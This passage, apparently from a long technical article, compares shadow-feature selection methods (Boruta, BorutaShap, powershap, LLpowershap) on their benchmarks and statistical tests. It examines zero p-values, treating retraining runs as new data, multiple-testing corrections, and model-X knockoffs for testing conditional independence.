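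Boruta's default settings are stricter. The cut-off is 0.01, and the package applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of features to allow for the number of tests. With 20 features, the effective cut-off is 0.0005, so even A would need 11 hits in a row to be confirmed. With 500 features, it would need 16. The default limit is 100 runs. In a 20-feature table, a feature that is still undecided at the last run is confirmed if it has at least 67 hits, rejected if it has 33 or fewer, and left tentative otherwise.

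To settle tentative features, analysts can either allow more runs or use a function called the "rough fix". The rough fix confirms a feature if its median score is higher than the best shadow's, and rejects it otherwise. According to the manual, this test is much weaker than Boruta. It would reject B, whose median is 0.07, because the best shadow's is 0.09. When Kursa and Rudnicki cut the ozone analysis short, two features were left tentative, and the rough fix classified both the same way as the longer analysis did.

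Results also depend on the software version. The 2010 version began with three rounds that compared features with the fifth-, third- and second-best shadow, because scores fluctuate most when the table still contains many irrelevant features. These rounds could reject features but not confirm them. According to the release notes on R-universe, a site that hosts R packages, version 4.0 dropped these rounds because properly adjusting the p-values seemed to make them redundant. Versions 1 and 2 effectively made no such adjustment, according to the manual.

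Removing rejected features makes the remaining scores more stable. Kursa and Rudnicki saw this on Madelon, an artificial dataset with 20 relevant features out of 500. As Boruta removed irrelevant features, the scores of the relevant ones rose, and one relevant feature whose score had been among those of the irrelevant features stood out after the first round. Removal also lowers the benchmark, because the highest shadow score is taken from fewer shadows. A feature like B may therefore do better in later runs, although its early misses still count against it.

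All this takes a lot of computation. Kursa (2016) avoids the enlarged table by replacing the random forest with random ferns, which are simplified trees that choose their tests at random. Because the choice does not depend on the outcome, the program can substitute shuffled values for a real feature and compute what a shadow would have scored, without adding a column. It then selects every feature that outscores the best of these implicit shadows, in one pass and without a binomial test. This method always finished within ten minutes, while Boruta took at least an hour, and 9.4 hours on average. However, random tests easily miss interactions between features when many features are irrelevant.

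### BorutaShap

BorutaShap follows the same steps but uses the global SHAP score in place of the Z score. It is written in Python and works with any tree-based model, including boosted trees. Keany (2020) reports in the README of *Boruta-Shap* that using SHAP scores made the method faster and the selected features better. To save more time, the software can compute Shapley values on a sample of the rows. It scores how unusual each row is, then draws increasingly large samples until the sample's scores have nearly the same distribution as those in the full table. Keany found that sampling can reduce the running time by up to 80 per cent.

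The README describes the test as a "two sided T-test of equality". A t-test checks whether two averages differ by more than the spread of the values would explain, so it uses the scores, not the hits. But Verhaeghe and colleagues describe BorutaShap's test as binomial, and the code of an adaptation in the Python package pyBIA counts hits and runs two one-sided binomial tests against a probability of one half. The README's wording is probably a mistake, since it closely follows the 2010 Boruta paper but adds a "T" before "test".

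The difference could change how a feature is classified. In the example, a t-test comparing B's average of 0.073 with the best shadow's 0.086 gives a p-value of about 0.03. At a cut-off of 0.05, it would reject B, which the binomial test leaves undecided. Anyone who reports results from BorutaShap should describe the test in the code they ran.

The two methods also handle "Z scores" differently. Boruta divides each feature's average importance by that feature's own variation between the trees that use it, which can change the ranking. BorutaShap has an option to normalise the scores, but in pyBIA's version this subtracts one constant from every column's score and divides every result by another, so the ranking and the hits stay the same.

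A smaller difference is in the Bonferroni correction. PyBIA divides the cut-off by the number of features still in the table, so the test becomes easier to pass as features drop out. The R package divides by the original number throughout, according to *Python Implementation of Boruta Feature Selection*, the PyPI page for BorutaPy, a separate Python version of Boruta.

### Powershap

Powershap adds one noise column instead of a shadow for every feature:

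1. Add a column of uniform random numbers to the table.
2. Train the model on a random 80 per cent of the rows, and compute every column's global SHAP score on the other 20 per cent.
3. Repeat with a new noise column and a new split of the rows. The default is ten runs to begin with, after which the software works out whether it needs more.
4. Average the noise column's scores over all the runs.
5. For each real feature, calculate the share of runs in which its score was lower than this average. Select the feature if the share is below a cut-off, by default 0.01.

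Written as a formula, the share is

p = (number of runs i in which x > sᵢ) / n

where x is the average noise score, sᵢ is the feature's score in run i and n is the number of runs. Verhaeghe and colleagues treat this share as a p-value, although they acknowledge that it is smaller than a correctly calculated one.

Powershap's developers describe the comparison as a heuristic version of a one-sample t-test, with the advantage of not assuming any particular distribution for the feature's scores. They take absolute values so that each feature has one score per run, which makes the comparison simpler than in shapicant, where each feature has two. If a model predicts several classes, each feature has a separate Shapley value for each class, and powershap uses the largest, as PyPI's page *Feature selection using statistical significance of shap values* explains.

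In the example, the average noise score is 0.050. B never scores below 0.06, so its p is 0 and powershap selects it. A also has a p of 0. C scores below 0.050 in five of the ten runs, so its p is 0.5 and powershap does not select it. With ten runs, p can only be a multiple of 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.01 selects only features that score above the noise average in every run.

A feature can pass this test by a very small margin. If a feature scored exactly 0.051 in every run, powershap would select it with a p of 0, even though the noise column scored higher than 0.051 in four runs out of ten. The formula accounts for variation in the feature's score but not in the noise column's score. It therefore favours features with steady scores, whether or not they are much better than noise.

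Madakkatel and Hyppönen describe the formula the other way round, with powershap averaging the feature's scores and ranking this average among the noise column's individual scores. That rule would account for the noise's variation, and it would change the result for B. The noise column scored above B's average of 0.073 once, in run 6, so p would be 0.1 and B would fail. Verhaeghe and colleagues' published formula and pseudocode both average the noise column's scores instead.

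### LLpowershap

LLpowershap keeps powershap's overall structure but changes the score, the benchmark and the test:

1. Add five noise columns, each from a different distribution.
2. Train the model and compute Shapley values of its loss on rows that played no part in training or early stopping.
3. Reverse the signs, so that a positive value means that the feature reduced the loss, and average each column's values over the rows.
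4. Record the highest of the five noise scores.
5. Repeat, with 20 runs to begin with.
6. For each real feature, compare its scores with the recorded noise scores in a Mann–Whitney test, and select the feature if the p-value is below 0.01.

The Mann–Whitney test compares every score in one list with every score in the other, so ten runs give 100 pairs. If the two lists come from the same distribution, the feature's score should be higher in about 50 pairs, counting each tie as half. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a count at least as high as the one observed. Madakkatel and Hyppönen chose this test because it does not assume that the scores follow a normal or other standard distribution. Unlike powershap's formula, the test accounts for variation in both the feature's scores and the noise scores.

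The example's scores are not loss-based, but they can still illustrate the test. Against the highest of the five noise columns, B wins 46.5 of the 100 pairs, for a p-value of about 0.62, so LLpowershap would not select it. A wins all 100 pairs and passes easily, while C wins only 11.

Boruta compares a feature's score only with noise scores from the same run, while the Mann–Whitney test compares it with noise scores from every run. If an unlucky split of the rows produces a poor model in one run, all the columns may score low in that run. The effect largely cancels out in Boruta's comparison, but the Mann–Whitney test also compares the feature's low score with noise from better runs, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

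### The benchmark matters more than the test

Three of the algorithms disagree about B. Boruta leaves it undecided, powershap selects it and LLpowershap doesn't. To see whether this is due to the benchmark or the test, one can apply each test to each benchmark:

| Benchmark for B | Hits (binomial p-value) | Mann–Whitney p-value | Powershap's p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single noise column | 9 of 10 (0.01) | 0.01 | 0 |
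| Highest of five noise columns | 4 of 10 (0.83) | 0.62 | 0.6 |
| Highest of twenty shadows | 2 of 10 (0.99) | 0.98 | 0.8 |

All these p-values are for the hypothesis that B is better than the benchmark. At a cut-off of 0.05, B passes every test against a single noise column and fails every test against the other two benchmarks. The outcome here depends much more on the benchmark than on the test. But a feature that only just beats its benchmark on average may well pass one test and fail another.

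The benchmark has this effect because the highest of many random scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. If an uninformative feature is exchangeable with k noise columns, each of the k + 1 columns is equally likely to come first in any one run. The feature therefore beats all the noise with a probability of 1/(k + 1). How far the benchmark rises depends on how much the noise scores vary. The figures below assume that they follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02, roughly as in the example:

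| Number of noise columns | Chance that an uninformative feature beats them all | Average of the highest noise score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.050 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.073 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.087 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.100 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.111 |

In Boruta and BorutaShap, the number of shadows depends on the number of features in the table. If the analyst adds 480 irrelevant columns to the 20-feature table, the benchmark rises and B is less likely to pass, although B's relationship with the outcome is unchanged. The calculation ignores the fact that more noise columns would also share the credit for chance patterns, lowering the score of each. Powershap and LLpowershap always use the same number of noise columns, so their benchmarks do not rise with the size of the table. However, every additional uninformative feature is another chance for a false positive.

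Boruta's binomial test makes the high benchmark even harder to pass. The test compares a feature's hit rate with one half, the rate for a feature that is evenly matched with the best shadow. In a table with 20 features, an uninformative feature would get a hit in only about 5 per cent of runs. A feature that gets hits in 30 per cent of runs does much better than that, yet Boruta will eventually reject it. Rejection therefore shows only that a feature usually scores lower than the best shadow, not that it carries no information.

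The number of features selected from real data is partly consistent with this. Madakkatel and Hyppönen applied seven selection methods to four datasets with between 294 and 2,828 features. BorutaShap selected the fewest features from each, which they suggest is because of the maximum-shadow rule. But when Verhaeghe and colleagues tested the methods on a dataset of CT scans, BorutaShap selected 162 of 384 features and powershap only 123. With that dataset's 41,347 training rows, chance patterns are weak, so even the best of 384 shadows probably scores low. Powershap's requirement that a feature beat the average noise score in every run may then be stricter than the maximum-shadow rule.

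### Softer benchmarks

Some versions of Boruta let the analyst compare features with a percentile of the shadow scores instead of the highest score. BorutaPy introduced this option because its developer found the maximum too strict for biological data. At a setting of 90, a feature gets a hit if it scores higher than about 90 per cent of the shadows. The default, 100, uses the highest shadow score.

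At a percentile setting of 90, an uninformative feature has about a 10 per cent chance of a hit, however many shadows there are. A percentile is therefore a more consistent benchmark than the maximum for comparing tables of different sizes. According to the documentation, a percentile is less strict in a table with thousands of features than in one with a few dozen. This is true relative to the maximum, because a setting of 90 places the threshold below the best two of 20 shadows, but below the best 200 of 2,000.

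If the shadow scores in the example follow the same normal distribution as above, their 90th percentile is about 0.076. B scores higher than that in four of the ten runs, and the binomial test leaves it undecided. At a setting of 50, the benchmark is the median shadow score, about 0.05, and B gets ten hits out of ten. An uninformative feature then has an even chance of a hit in each run, as the binomial test assumes. Any setting well above 50 makes the test stricter than its stated cut-off, while one below 50 would accept many uninformative features.

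The Python package arfs includes a version of Boruta called Leshy, which uses SHAP scores by default. Its documentation gives the default percentile as 100, but the code sets it to 90, so an analyst may be using a softer benchmark without knowing it. Two studies that report using "Boruta with SHAP" at default settings could therefore have used different benchmarks.

A much more lenient rule compares each feature with the average of all the shadows. RF-ACE, a descendant of the artificial contrast method, trains 20 models and uses a t-test to check whether a feature's average score is higher than the shadows' average. *Robustness of Random Forest-based gene selection methods* (Kursa, 2013) compared RF-ACE with Boruta on four gene-expression datasets, repeating each analysis on 30 random resamples of the patients. RF-ACE selected between 62 and 99 per cent of the genes. In the most extreme case,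 it selected an average of 1,569 out of 1,586, while Boruta, using unnormalised importance scores from a random forest, selected 808.

A gene that is truly related to a disease should be selected in most resamples. Kursa counted the genes that each method selected more often than chance would explain. RF-ACE had no such genes in two of the datasets, and in the other two they made up at most a fifth of its selections. They made up 50 to 58 per cent of Boruta's selections when it used the same unnormalised scores. Kursa is one of Boruta's authors, but the number of genes that RF-ACE selected is hard to defend. About half the uninformative features score above the average shadow, and any that do so consistently will pass a t-test after enough runs.

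The two methods also remove different things between runs. Kursa and Rudnicki (2011), in *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest*, explain that Boruta removes the features it has rejected, to make the scores more reliable. The original artificial contrast method removes the effects of the features it has already found important, so that weaker ones can be detected. This could help a feature like B, because a strong feature such as A would no longer compete with it for splits.

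Another way to set the benchmark is to estimate directly how often chance would produce a given score. The same paper describes a method by Huynh-Thu and colleagues that ranks the features, shuffles all those below a certain rank together, and retrains about 1,000 times to see how high the shuffled features can score. It then repeats this for the next rank down. With ten relevant features, the method requires training at least 11,000 forests. Kursa and Rudnicki estimate that this is more than a hundred times the computation Boruta needs, so they left the method out of their tests.

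### What absolute, signed and loss-based scores measure

How meaningful a noise benchmark is depends on the score used to calculate it. Suppose a noise column changes a model's output on four unseen rows by +0.06, −0.04, +0.05 and −0.05. The mean absolute value, which is the global SHAP score that BorutaShap and powershap use, is 0.05, but the mean of the signed values is only 0.005. If two changes move the prediction towards the recorded outcome and two move it away by similar amounts, the loss-based values also average roughly zero.

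To pass on the absolute score, a real feature has to change the model's output more than noise does, but it does not have to improve the predictions. The signed average measures only whether a feature pushes predictions up or down overall.

The loss-based score measures whether the feature makes the predictions more accurate. LLpowershap uses the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded outcome. For a prediction of 90 per cent, the loss is 0.11 if the prediction is right and 2.30 if it is wrong.

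Madakkatel and Hyppönen explain the advantage of loss-based Shapley values with two patients who have identical features but different recorded outcomes, because someone entered the first patient's outcome incorrectly. The first patient is in the training data, and the model uses a noise column to fit the error. The second is in the test data. The model gives both patients the same prediction, so the noise column has the same ordinary Shapley value for both, and an absolute score counts it as equally important for each. The loss-based value is favourable for the first patient, because the noise helped the model reproduce the wrong outcome, but it shows little benefit or even harm for the second.

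The choice of score also affects which benchmark is suitable. Absolute noise scores are always positive, so even a single noise column sets a positive threshold. Loss-based noise scores on unseen rows are close to zero and can be negative. In the simulations by Madakkatel and Hyppönen, their averages were roughly 50 to 1,000 times smaller than those of informative features. A single noise column would then set a threshold near zero, and an uninformative feature could exceed it through a slight chance improvement in accuracy. This may be why selection with one column kept so many uninformative features when they tried it with loss-based scores. Taking the highest of five noise scores raises the threshold above zero in most runs, and few informative features should fall below it because they score so much higher than noise.

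The absolute score and the loss-based score can disagree about an overfitted feature such as González's gene column. That column would easily beat a uniform noise column on the absolute score. But if the weights fitted to its genes reflect only chance, they will move predictions on new rows the wrong way about as often as the right way, so its loss-based score will be near or below zero.

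## Repeated training, p-values and power

In the ten-run example, powershap gave features A and B a p-value of 0. A valid p-value is always above zero, because an uninformative feature could do as well as A and B by luck.

### P-values of zero

Phipson and Smyth (2010) point out in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that the same mistake is common in genetics. They consider a Monte Carlo test, in which the analyst calculates one score from the real data and m more from artificial data for which the null hypothesis is true. Many programs report the p-value as b/m, where b is the number of artificial scores at least as high as the real one.

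If the null hypothesis is true, the real score is just one of m + 1 interchangeable scores, so it is equally likely to have any rank among them. It comes first with a probability of 1/(m + 1), not 0. The probability that b or fewer artificial scores match or beat it is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

and this is the correct p-value. A program that compares b/m with a cut-off of α has an actual false-positive rate of (⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1), where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. With ten artificial scores and a cut-off of 0.01, the rate is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

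With the correction, ten runs are too few for a cut-off of 0.01, because the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or 0.091. Getting below 0.01 takes 100 runs, but 99 are enough if a p-value of exactly 0.01 also counts as significant. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* explains that the false-positive rate then equals the cut-off exactly, because 0.01 × (99 + 1) is a whole number.

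Verhaeghe and colleagues give the corrected formula but choose not to use it. It would need a cut-off of 1/n for n runs, and a cut-off that changes with n would complicate the calculation powershap uses to decide how many runs to perform. They also want to keep the number of runs low. Their choice has little effect on which features powershap selects. Up to 100 runs, the uncorrected formula with a cut-off of 0.01 and the corrected one with a cut-off of 1/n both select exactly the features that score above the noise average in every run. But the uncorrected formula gives these features a p-value of 0, which greatly overstates the evidence.

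Even with the correction, the fraction of powershap runs in which a feature scores below the noise average is not a proper Monte Carlo p-value. Phipson and Smyth compare one real score with many artificial ones, but powershap compares many real scores with one noise average. The argument from ranks does not apply because an average varies less than a single score, so the two are not interchangeable.

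How often an uninformative feature passes powershap's test depends on how its scores vary between runs. The feature's values are the same in every run, so its scores are not independent draws. If they were, and came from the same normal distribution as the noise scores, all ten would exceed the noise average only about 0.6 per cent of the time, and the test would be strict enough despite its formula.

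### Deciding how many runs to perform

Each run means training another model, so powershap has an automatic mode that tries to perform no more runs than necessary:

1. Perform ten runs.
2. For each feature, subtract the average noise score from the feature's average score and divide by the pooled standard deviation, which combines the variation of both. The result is the effect size, d.
3. Calculate how many runs a t-test would need to detect an effect of that size with a cut-off of 0.01 and a power of 0.99.
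4. Take the largest number required by any feature that currently passes the test. If it exceeds the number of runs so far, add the missing runs, but no more than ten at a time, and return to step 2.

According to Madakkatel and Hyppönen, the software adds runs at most three times by default, to avoid an endless calculation.

For step 3, powershap assumes that the test statistic follows a t-distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails. The distribution is centred on zero if the feature is no better than noise, and shifts by about d√I if it is better, where d is the effect size and I is the number of runs. Powershap uses the Python library statsmodels to find the I at which 99 per cent of the shifted distribution lies beyond the cut-off. An effect size of 1 requires about 25 runs, and an effect size of 0.5 requires about 90.

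The paper's formula for the pooled standard deviation is unusual. With σ₁ and σ₂ as the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, the powershap paper gives

√(σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2

while LLpowershap uses the standard formula

√((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

The first is smaller by a factor of √2, which makes d larger by the same factor and roughly halves the required number of runs. For feature B in the ten-run example, the first formula gives an effect size of 1.9, which requires about nine runs, so powershap would stop after the first ten. The standard formula gives 1.3, which requires about 15. The difference may be only a misprint, in which case it doesn't affect the software.

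LLpowershap first tests whether the feature's scores and the noise scores have equal variance. If they don't, it uses Glass's delta, which calculates the effect size from the feature's standard deviation alone. In the simulations by Madakkatel and Hyppönen, the standard deviation was 5 to 100 times larger for informative features' scores than for noise scores. Glass's delta is then about 30 per cent smaller than the usual effect size, so using it roughly doubles the required number of runs.

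The powershap paper defines a false negative as an uninformative feature that the test flags as informative, which is normally called a false positive. The terms are reversed because the paper's null hypothesis, that the noise is no more important than the feature, is true for informative features. PyPI's page on powershap uses the normal term but applies it to the wrong quantity, stating that a power of 0.99 "represents a false positive probability of 0.01". In standard usage, the cut-off limits false positives, while a power of 0.99 means that the test misses 1 per cent of informative features with the given effect size.

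A more serious problem is that the power calculation does not match the selection rule. More runs increase the power of a t-test, but Powershap's actual rule requires a feature to score above the noise average in every run (with up to 100 runs), so each extra run is another chance for an informative feature to be rejected. A feature that scores above the average in 99 per cent of runs has a 90 per cent chance of passing after ten runs, but only 67 per cent after forty. Extra runs help to exclude uninformative features, which is what Verhaeghe and colleagues want from them, but the power calculation does not measure this. The mismatch is smaller in LLpowershap, because its Mann–Whitney test becomes more powerful with more runs.

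### Why more runs are not more data

A t-test treats each score as an independent observation. In a medical trial, 100 patients provide more evidence than 10 because each patient adds information about the population. Training another model on the same real features and outcome adds no such information. It only shows how much the scores vary with the random seed, the split of the rows and the noise column.

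In a finite table, an uninformative feature always has some chance correlation with the outcome. This correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, where n is the number of rows. With 1,000 rows, about one uninformative feature in twenty has a correlation of 0.062 or more in absolute value, which a model can't distinguish from a weak real one. The feature has the same correlation in every run, while the noise column gets a new one each time and reaches 0.062 in only about one run in twenty.

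Splitting the rows differently in each run changes the feature's correlation only a little. If each run trains on a random 80 per cent of the rows, 80 per cent of the variance in the feature's chance correlation is common to all the runs.

To see what this does to the p-values, suppose that a column's score depends only on the strength of its correlation with the outcome, and that each run has one noise column. A feature with a correlation of 0.062 would then beat the noise in about 95 per cent of runs. One uninformative feature in four would win at least 75 per cent of the time. For a feature that wins exactly 75 per cent of its comparisons, the p-values develop as follows:

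| Runs | Wins | Binomial test | Mann–Whitney test | (losses + 1) / (runs + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 75 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000000005 | 0.26 |

The binomial and Mann–Whitney tests check whether the feature wins more than half the time. It does, and every additional run makes this more certain. But half of all uninformative features by chance score higher than the typical noise column, and so win more than half the time. With enough runs, both tests would select all the features in that half.

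The last column shows how often noise does as well as the feature. It settles at 0.25, the true proportion of noise columns that do better than this feature by chance. More runs make the estimate more precise without making the feature look better.

Retraining with new noise is therefore useful, because each new column gives another score that an uninformative feature can get with this outcome. But it is a mistake to compare the feature with the middle of the noise scores instead of their upper end. Madakkatel and Hyppönen describe powershap as ranking the feature's average score among the individual noise scores, which avoids this mistake. With Phipson and Smyth's correction, that rule would be close to a valid test, though it would need 100 runs for a cut-off of 0.01.

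Powershap's actual rule is harder to assess, because it depends on how much the feature's score varies between runs. If the score didn't vary, every uninformative feature above the noise average would pass, which is about 42 per cent of all uninformative features under the same simple assumptions. In practice, different seeds and splits push most of these features below the average in at least one run. More uninformative features could therefore pass if the model gives more stable scores.

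### Would held-out rows solve the problem?

Powershap and LLpowershap calculate their scores on rows held back from training. In a single run, this largely rules out chance correlations, because one that arises in the training rows is unlikely to recur in the held-out rows. Over many runs, however, each row is sometimes used for training and sometimes held out. A chance correlation in the table as a whole therefore tends to appear in both sets, so holding rows back may not rule it out.

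If a model fits a straight line to a single uninformative feature, and the 80/20 splits are random, the feature lowers the average squared error on held-out rows when its correlation with the outcome in the whole table is stronger than about 1.5/√n. With 1,000 rows, this threshold is 0.047, and about 13 per cent of uninformative features exceed it. Loss-based scores are therefore also vulnerable to chance correlations, although LLpowershap's benchmark, the highest of five noise scores, excludes some of these features.

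A more reliable check is to split the rows into two halves first and run the whole procedure separately on each. Chance correlations in one half are independent of those in the other, so an uninformative feature would have to be selected by chance twice to pass. However, each half has fewer rows, which makes weak informative features harder to detect.

### Published warnings

The papers on powershap and LLpowershap do not discuss this limit, but statisticians have described it for closely related tests. In *Danger*, Strobl and Zeileis (2008) examined a test by Breiman and Cutler, who developed the standard random forest software. The test divides a feature's average permutation importance by its standard error, which is the standard deviation across trees divided by the square root of the number of trees. Growing more trees therefore shrinks the standard error without adding data.

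Strobl and Zeileis simulated tables with 100, 200 or 500 rows, in which one of five features was informative, and trained forests of 100, 200 or 500 trees. They repeated each combination 1,000 times. The power of the test increased with the number of trees, which the user can set freely. It decreased with the number of rows, and was zero when there were many rows relative to the number of trees. They concluded that these properties invalidate any claim of significance based on the test. Adding runs to a shadow-feature procedure increases the power of a t-test in the same way.

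*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) makes a similar point about retraining on different samples of one table. The samples overlap, so the scores are not independent and the usual formula underestimates their variance. One remedy is a correction by Nadeau and Bengio. The usual variance of an average over k runs is s²/k, where s is the standard deviation of the scores. The correction changes this to

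s² × (1/k + n_test/n_train)

where n_test and n_train are the numbers of held-out and training rows. With an 80/20 split, the second term is 0.25. The corrected standard error is 1.9 times the usual one after ten runs and 5.1 times after 100, and it never falls below half of s. More runs therefore can't make a small difference look significant.

The correction is only approximate. According to *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025), it relies on strong assumptions that often fail in practice, but still improves the estimate. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for feature importance, gives an example with correlated features in which the confidence intervals were very narrow without the correction and much wider with it. Researchers have tested the correction mainly on permutation importance, and *xplainfi* describes its use with other scores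 as experimental. It would need separate testing for Shapley values and for comparisons with redrawn noise.

Repeating an analysis with different seeds is still the right way to measure the randomness of training. *Tree Depth and Sample-Quality-Associated Features* (2026) used this method to test whether limiting tree depth changes which genes Boruta selects. It compared the change with the disagreement between two runs that had the same depth but different seeds. This is a sensible way to judge a setting of the algorithm, but two seeds selecting the same gene doesn't mean that a new group of patients would give the same result.

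### How the highest shadow limits the damage

Boruta's binomial test also treats retraining as new data, but its benchmark largely makes up for this, because an uninformative feature has to beat the best of many shadows in more than half the runs. If scores again depend only on chance correlations, the proportion of uninformative features that can do this with k shadows is 1 − 2^(−1/k):

| Number of shadows | Uninformative features that win more than half the time |
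|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 20 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 0.14% |

If all 100 features in a table were uninformative, Boruta would eventually confirm about 0.7 of them on average. With 500 features the average is still about 0.7, because the stricter benchmark offsets the larger number of features. A stricter cut-off for the binomial test would change only the number of runs needed to reach this average. The calculation ignores the drop in the benchmark when Boruta removes the shadows of rejected features.

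Kursa and Rudnicki (2011) acknowledge that finite tables produce random correlations, especially when they have few rows and many features. They tested Boruta by adding columns of uniform noise to four real datasets, for a total of 125 to 2,000 columns. In three of the datasets, the number of noise columns that Boruta confirmed rose from about two to about six, roughly one more each time the total number of columns doubled. In the fourth, it stayed about the same.

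These figures are higher than the simple calculation predicts. Removing shadows may be part of the reason, and versions of Boruta from that period effectively lacked a correction for multiple tests. Kursa and Rudnicki suggest that the high variance of uniform noise made false patterns more likely, and call the results a worst case.

Their other test supports this view. They took data on 3,051 genes from 38 leukaemia patients and added shuffled copies of 1,000 of the genes. Boruta never confirmed a shuffled gene in 15 repetitions, whatever the size of the forest. But the calculation above predicts only about 0.2 false positives among 1,000 such columns, so the result does not show that Boruta is immune to chance correlations.

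Some users of Boruta worry instead about shadow features that correlate with the outcome by chance, which can easily happen in tables with few rows. *Pilot Study to Discover Candidate Biomarkers for Autism* (2024) describes a variant for such tables, called r-Boruta. The analyst generates 100,000 random columns, finds the strongest correlation between any of them and the outcome, and multiplies it by 100 to set the percentile of the shadow scores that a feature must beat. With 1,000 rows, the strongest correlation would be about 0.14, and a setting of 14 would let most uninformative features through. Even in a small table, the adjustment addresses the less serious problem, because chance correlations in the shadow features change with every shuffle, while those in the real features stay the same.

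### Testing many features at once

With a cut-off of 0.01, even a valid test lets through, on average, five out of 500 uninformative features. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one such feature passes is more than 99 per cent.

The Bonferroni correction would lower the cut-off to 0.01/500, or 0.00002, but a p-value of zero would still pass. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, none related to the outcome, each tested with 1,000 artificial scores. About 30 genes would get an uncorrected p-value of zero and remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. In powershap, likewise, a feature that wins every run passes at any cut-off above zero. With the corrected formula, it would have to win 50,000 runs in a row to pass at 0.00002.

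The published powershap and LLpowershap algorithms do not correct for the number of features, whereas the R version of Boruta and pyBIA's adaptation of BorutaShap do so with the Bonferroni correction. According to *Tree Depth and Sample-Quality-Associated Features*, BorutaPy first applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to limit the false discovery rate (the expected share of uninformative features among those selected), and then applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of runs.

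The second step is needed because Boruta repeats its test after every run, which gives a feature many chances to cross the cut-off by luck. Correcting only for the number of features doesn't account for these repeated tests. Powershap's automatic mode also uses the results so far to decide whether to continue, but its p-values aren't adjusted for this.

None of these corrections can fix a p-value calculated by counting repeated training runs as new data. The uninformative feature that wins 75 per cent of its comparisons would pass the Mann–Whitney test at a cut-off of 0.00002 after about 46 runs, and the binomial test well before 100. Dividing the cut-off by 500 therefore only delays this false positive.

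## Knockoffs and other tests with proven error rates

One weakness of shadow-feature tests is that they count repeated runs as new data. Another is that shuffling a column to create its shadow breaks its links to the other columns as well as to the outcome.

Suppose that survival depends on the level of one blood protein, X₁, and on luck:

Y = X₁ + ε

where X₁ and ε are independent and normal with a variance of 1. A second protein, X₂, has no effect of its own but rises and falls with X₁, with a correlation of 0.8. X₂ then has a correlation of 0.57 with Y, while its shadow has a correlation of about zero. A random forest will split on X₂ whenever X₁ is missing from the random subset of columns it considers, so X₂ will outscore its shadow in nearly every run. More patients would only make this more certain.

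This is an error only under some null hypotheses. X₂ carries information about survival, and Boruta is designed to find every such feature. But an analyst who selects X₂ because it beat its shadow may conclude that it adds information beyond X₁, and comparing X₂ with its shadow doesn't test that.

### Conditional independence

The null hypothesis that fits this question is conditional independence. It holds for a feature if, once all the other features are known, the feature gives no further information about the outcome. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, write it as

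Hⱼ: Y ⫫ Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ

where X₋ⱼ stands for all the features except Xⱼ. The hypothesis is true for X₂ and false for X₁. If the outcome follows a linear model, it usually amounts to a coefficient of zero in a regression on all the features.

A test of this hypothesis selects fewer features than a test of whether a feature is informative at all. Whether the hypothesis is true also depends on which columns the table contains. If the table did not include X₁, the hypothesis would be false for X₂.

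### Building a knockoff

A test of conditional independence needs noise that keeps the correlations that shuffling destroys. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2015) showed how to construct such noise for linear regression. The knockoff of X₂ has the same correlation with X₁ as X₂ does, and the knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the originals. Only the correlation between a feature and its own knockoff is left to choose, and it should be as low as possible because a model cannot distinguish a feature from a near-copy.

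Candès, Fan, Janson and Lv extended the method in 2018 to outcomes that follow any model, linear or not. This version, called model-X knockoffs, has two requirements:

1. If any set of features trades places with its knockoffs, the joint distribution of all the columns stays the same.
2. The knockoffs depend on the features but not on the outcome.

The first is a form of exchangeability, and it must hold for every possible set of swaps. When the features follow a joint normal distribution, a formula gives suitable knockoffs. For the two proteins, it works out as

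knockoff of X₁ = −0.11 X₁ + 0.89 X₂ + 0.60 Z

knockoff of X₂ = 0.89 X₁ − 0.11 X₂ + 0.60 Z

where Z is a new standard normal random number for each patient. The columns then have the following correlations:

| Column | Correlation with X₁ | Correlation with Y |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0.71 |
| Knockoff of X₁ | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| X₂ | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Knockoff of X₂ | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Shadow of either | 0 | 0 |

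X₂ no longer has an advantage over its noise column. X₁ still does, but its advantage is smaller than it would be over a shadow, and it shrinks as the features become more alike. If the two proteins had a correlation of 0.95, the same method would give X₁ a knockoff that correlates with it at 0.90 and with Y at 0.64, which is hard to distinguish from X₁'s own 0.71 in a small table. Knockoffs therefore have less power when features are strongly correlated.

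### From scores to a selection

The analyst trains a model on the features and knockoffs together and computes a statistic W for each feature, usually its importance score minus its knockoff's score. Any statistic works if swapping the feature and its knockoff changes the statistic's sign. Barber and Candès used the lasso, a linear regression whose penalty keeps most coefficients at zero. Relaxing the penalty lets features enter the model one by one. W is larger in magnitude the earlier either member of the pair enters, and it is positive if the real feature enters first.

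For a feature that satisfies the null hypothesis, W is as likely to be negative as positive, whatever its size. The number of large negative values therefore shows how many large positive values are probably due to chance. For a target false discovery rate q, the rule finds the smallest cut-off t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects the features with W ≥ t. Suppose that q is 0.20, and that at some cut-off 12 features have a W of at least t while one has a W of −t or less. The ratio is (1 + 1)/12, or about 0.17, so the rule can select the 12 features. If a lower cut-off admitted 20 features but had four on the negative side, the ratio would be 5/20, or 0.25, and that cut-off would fail.

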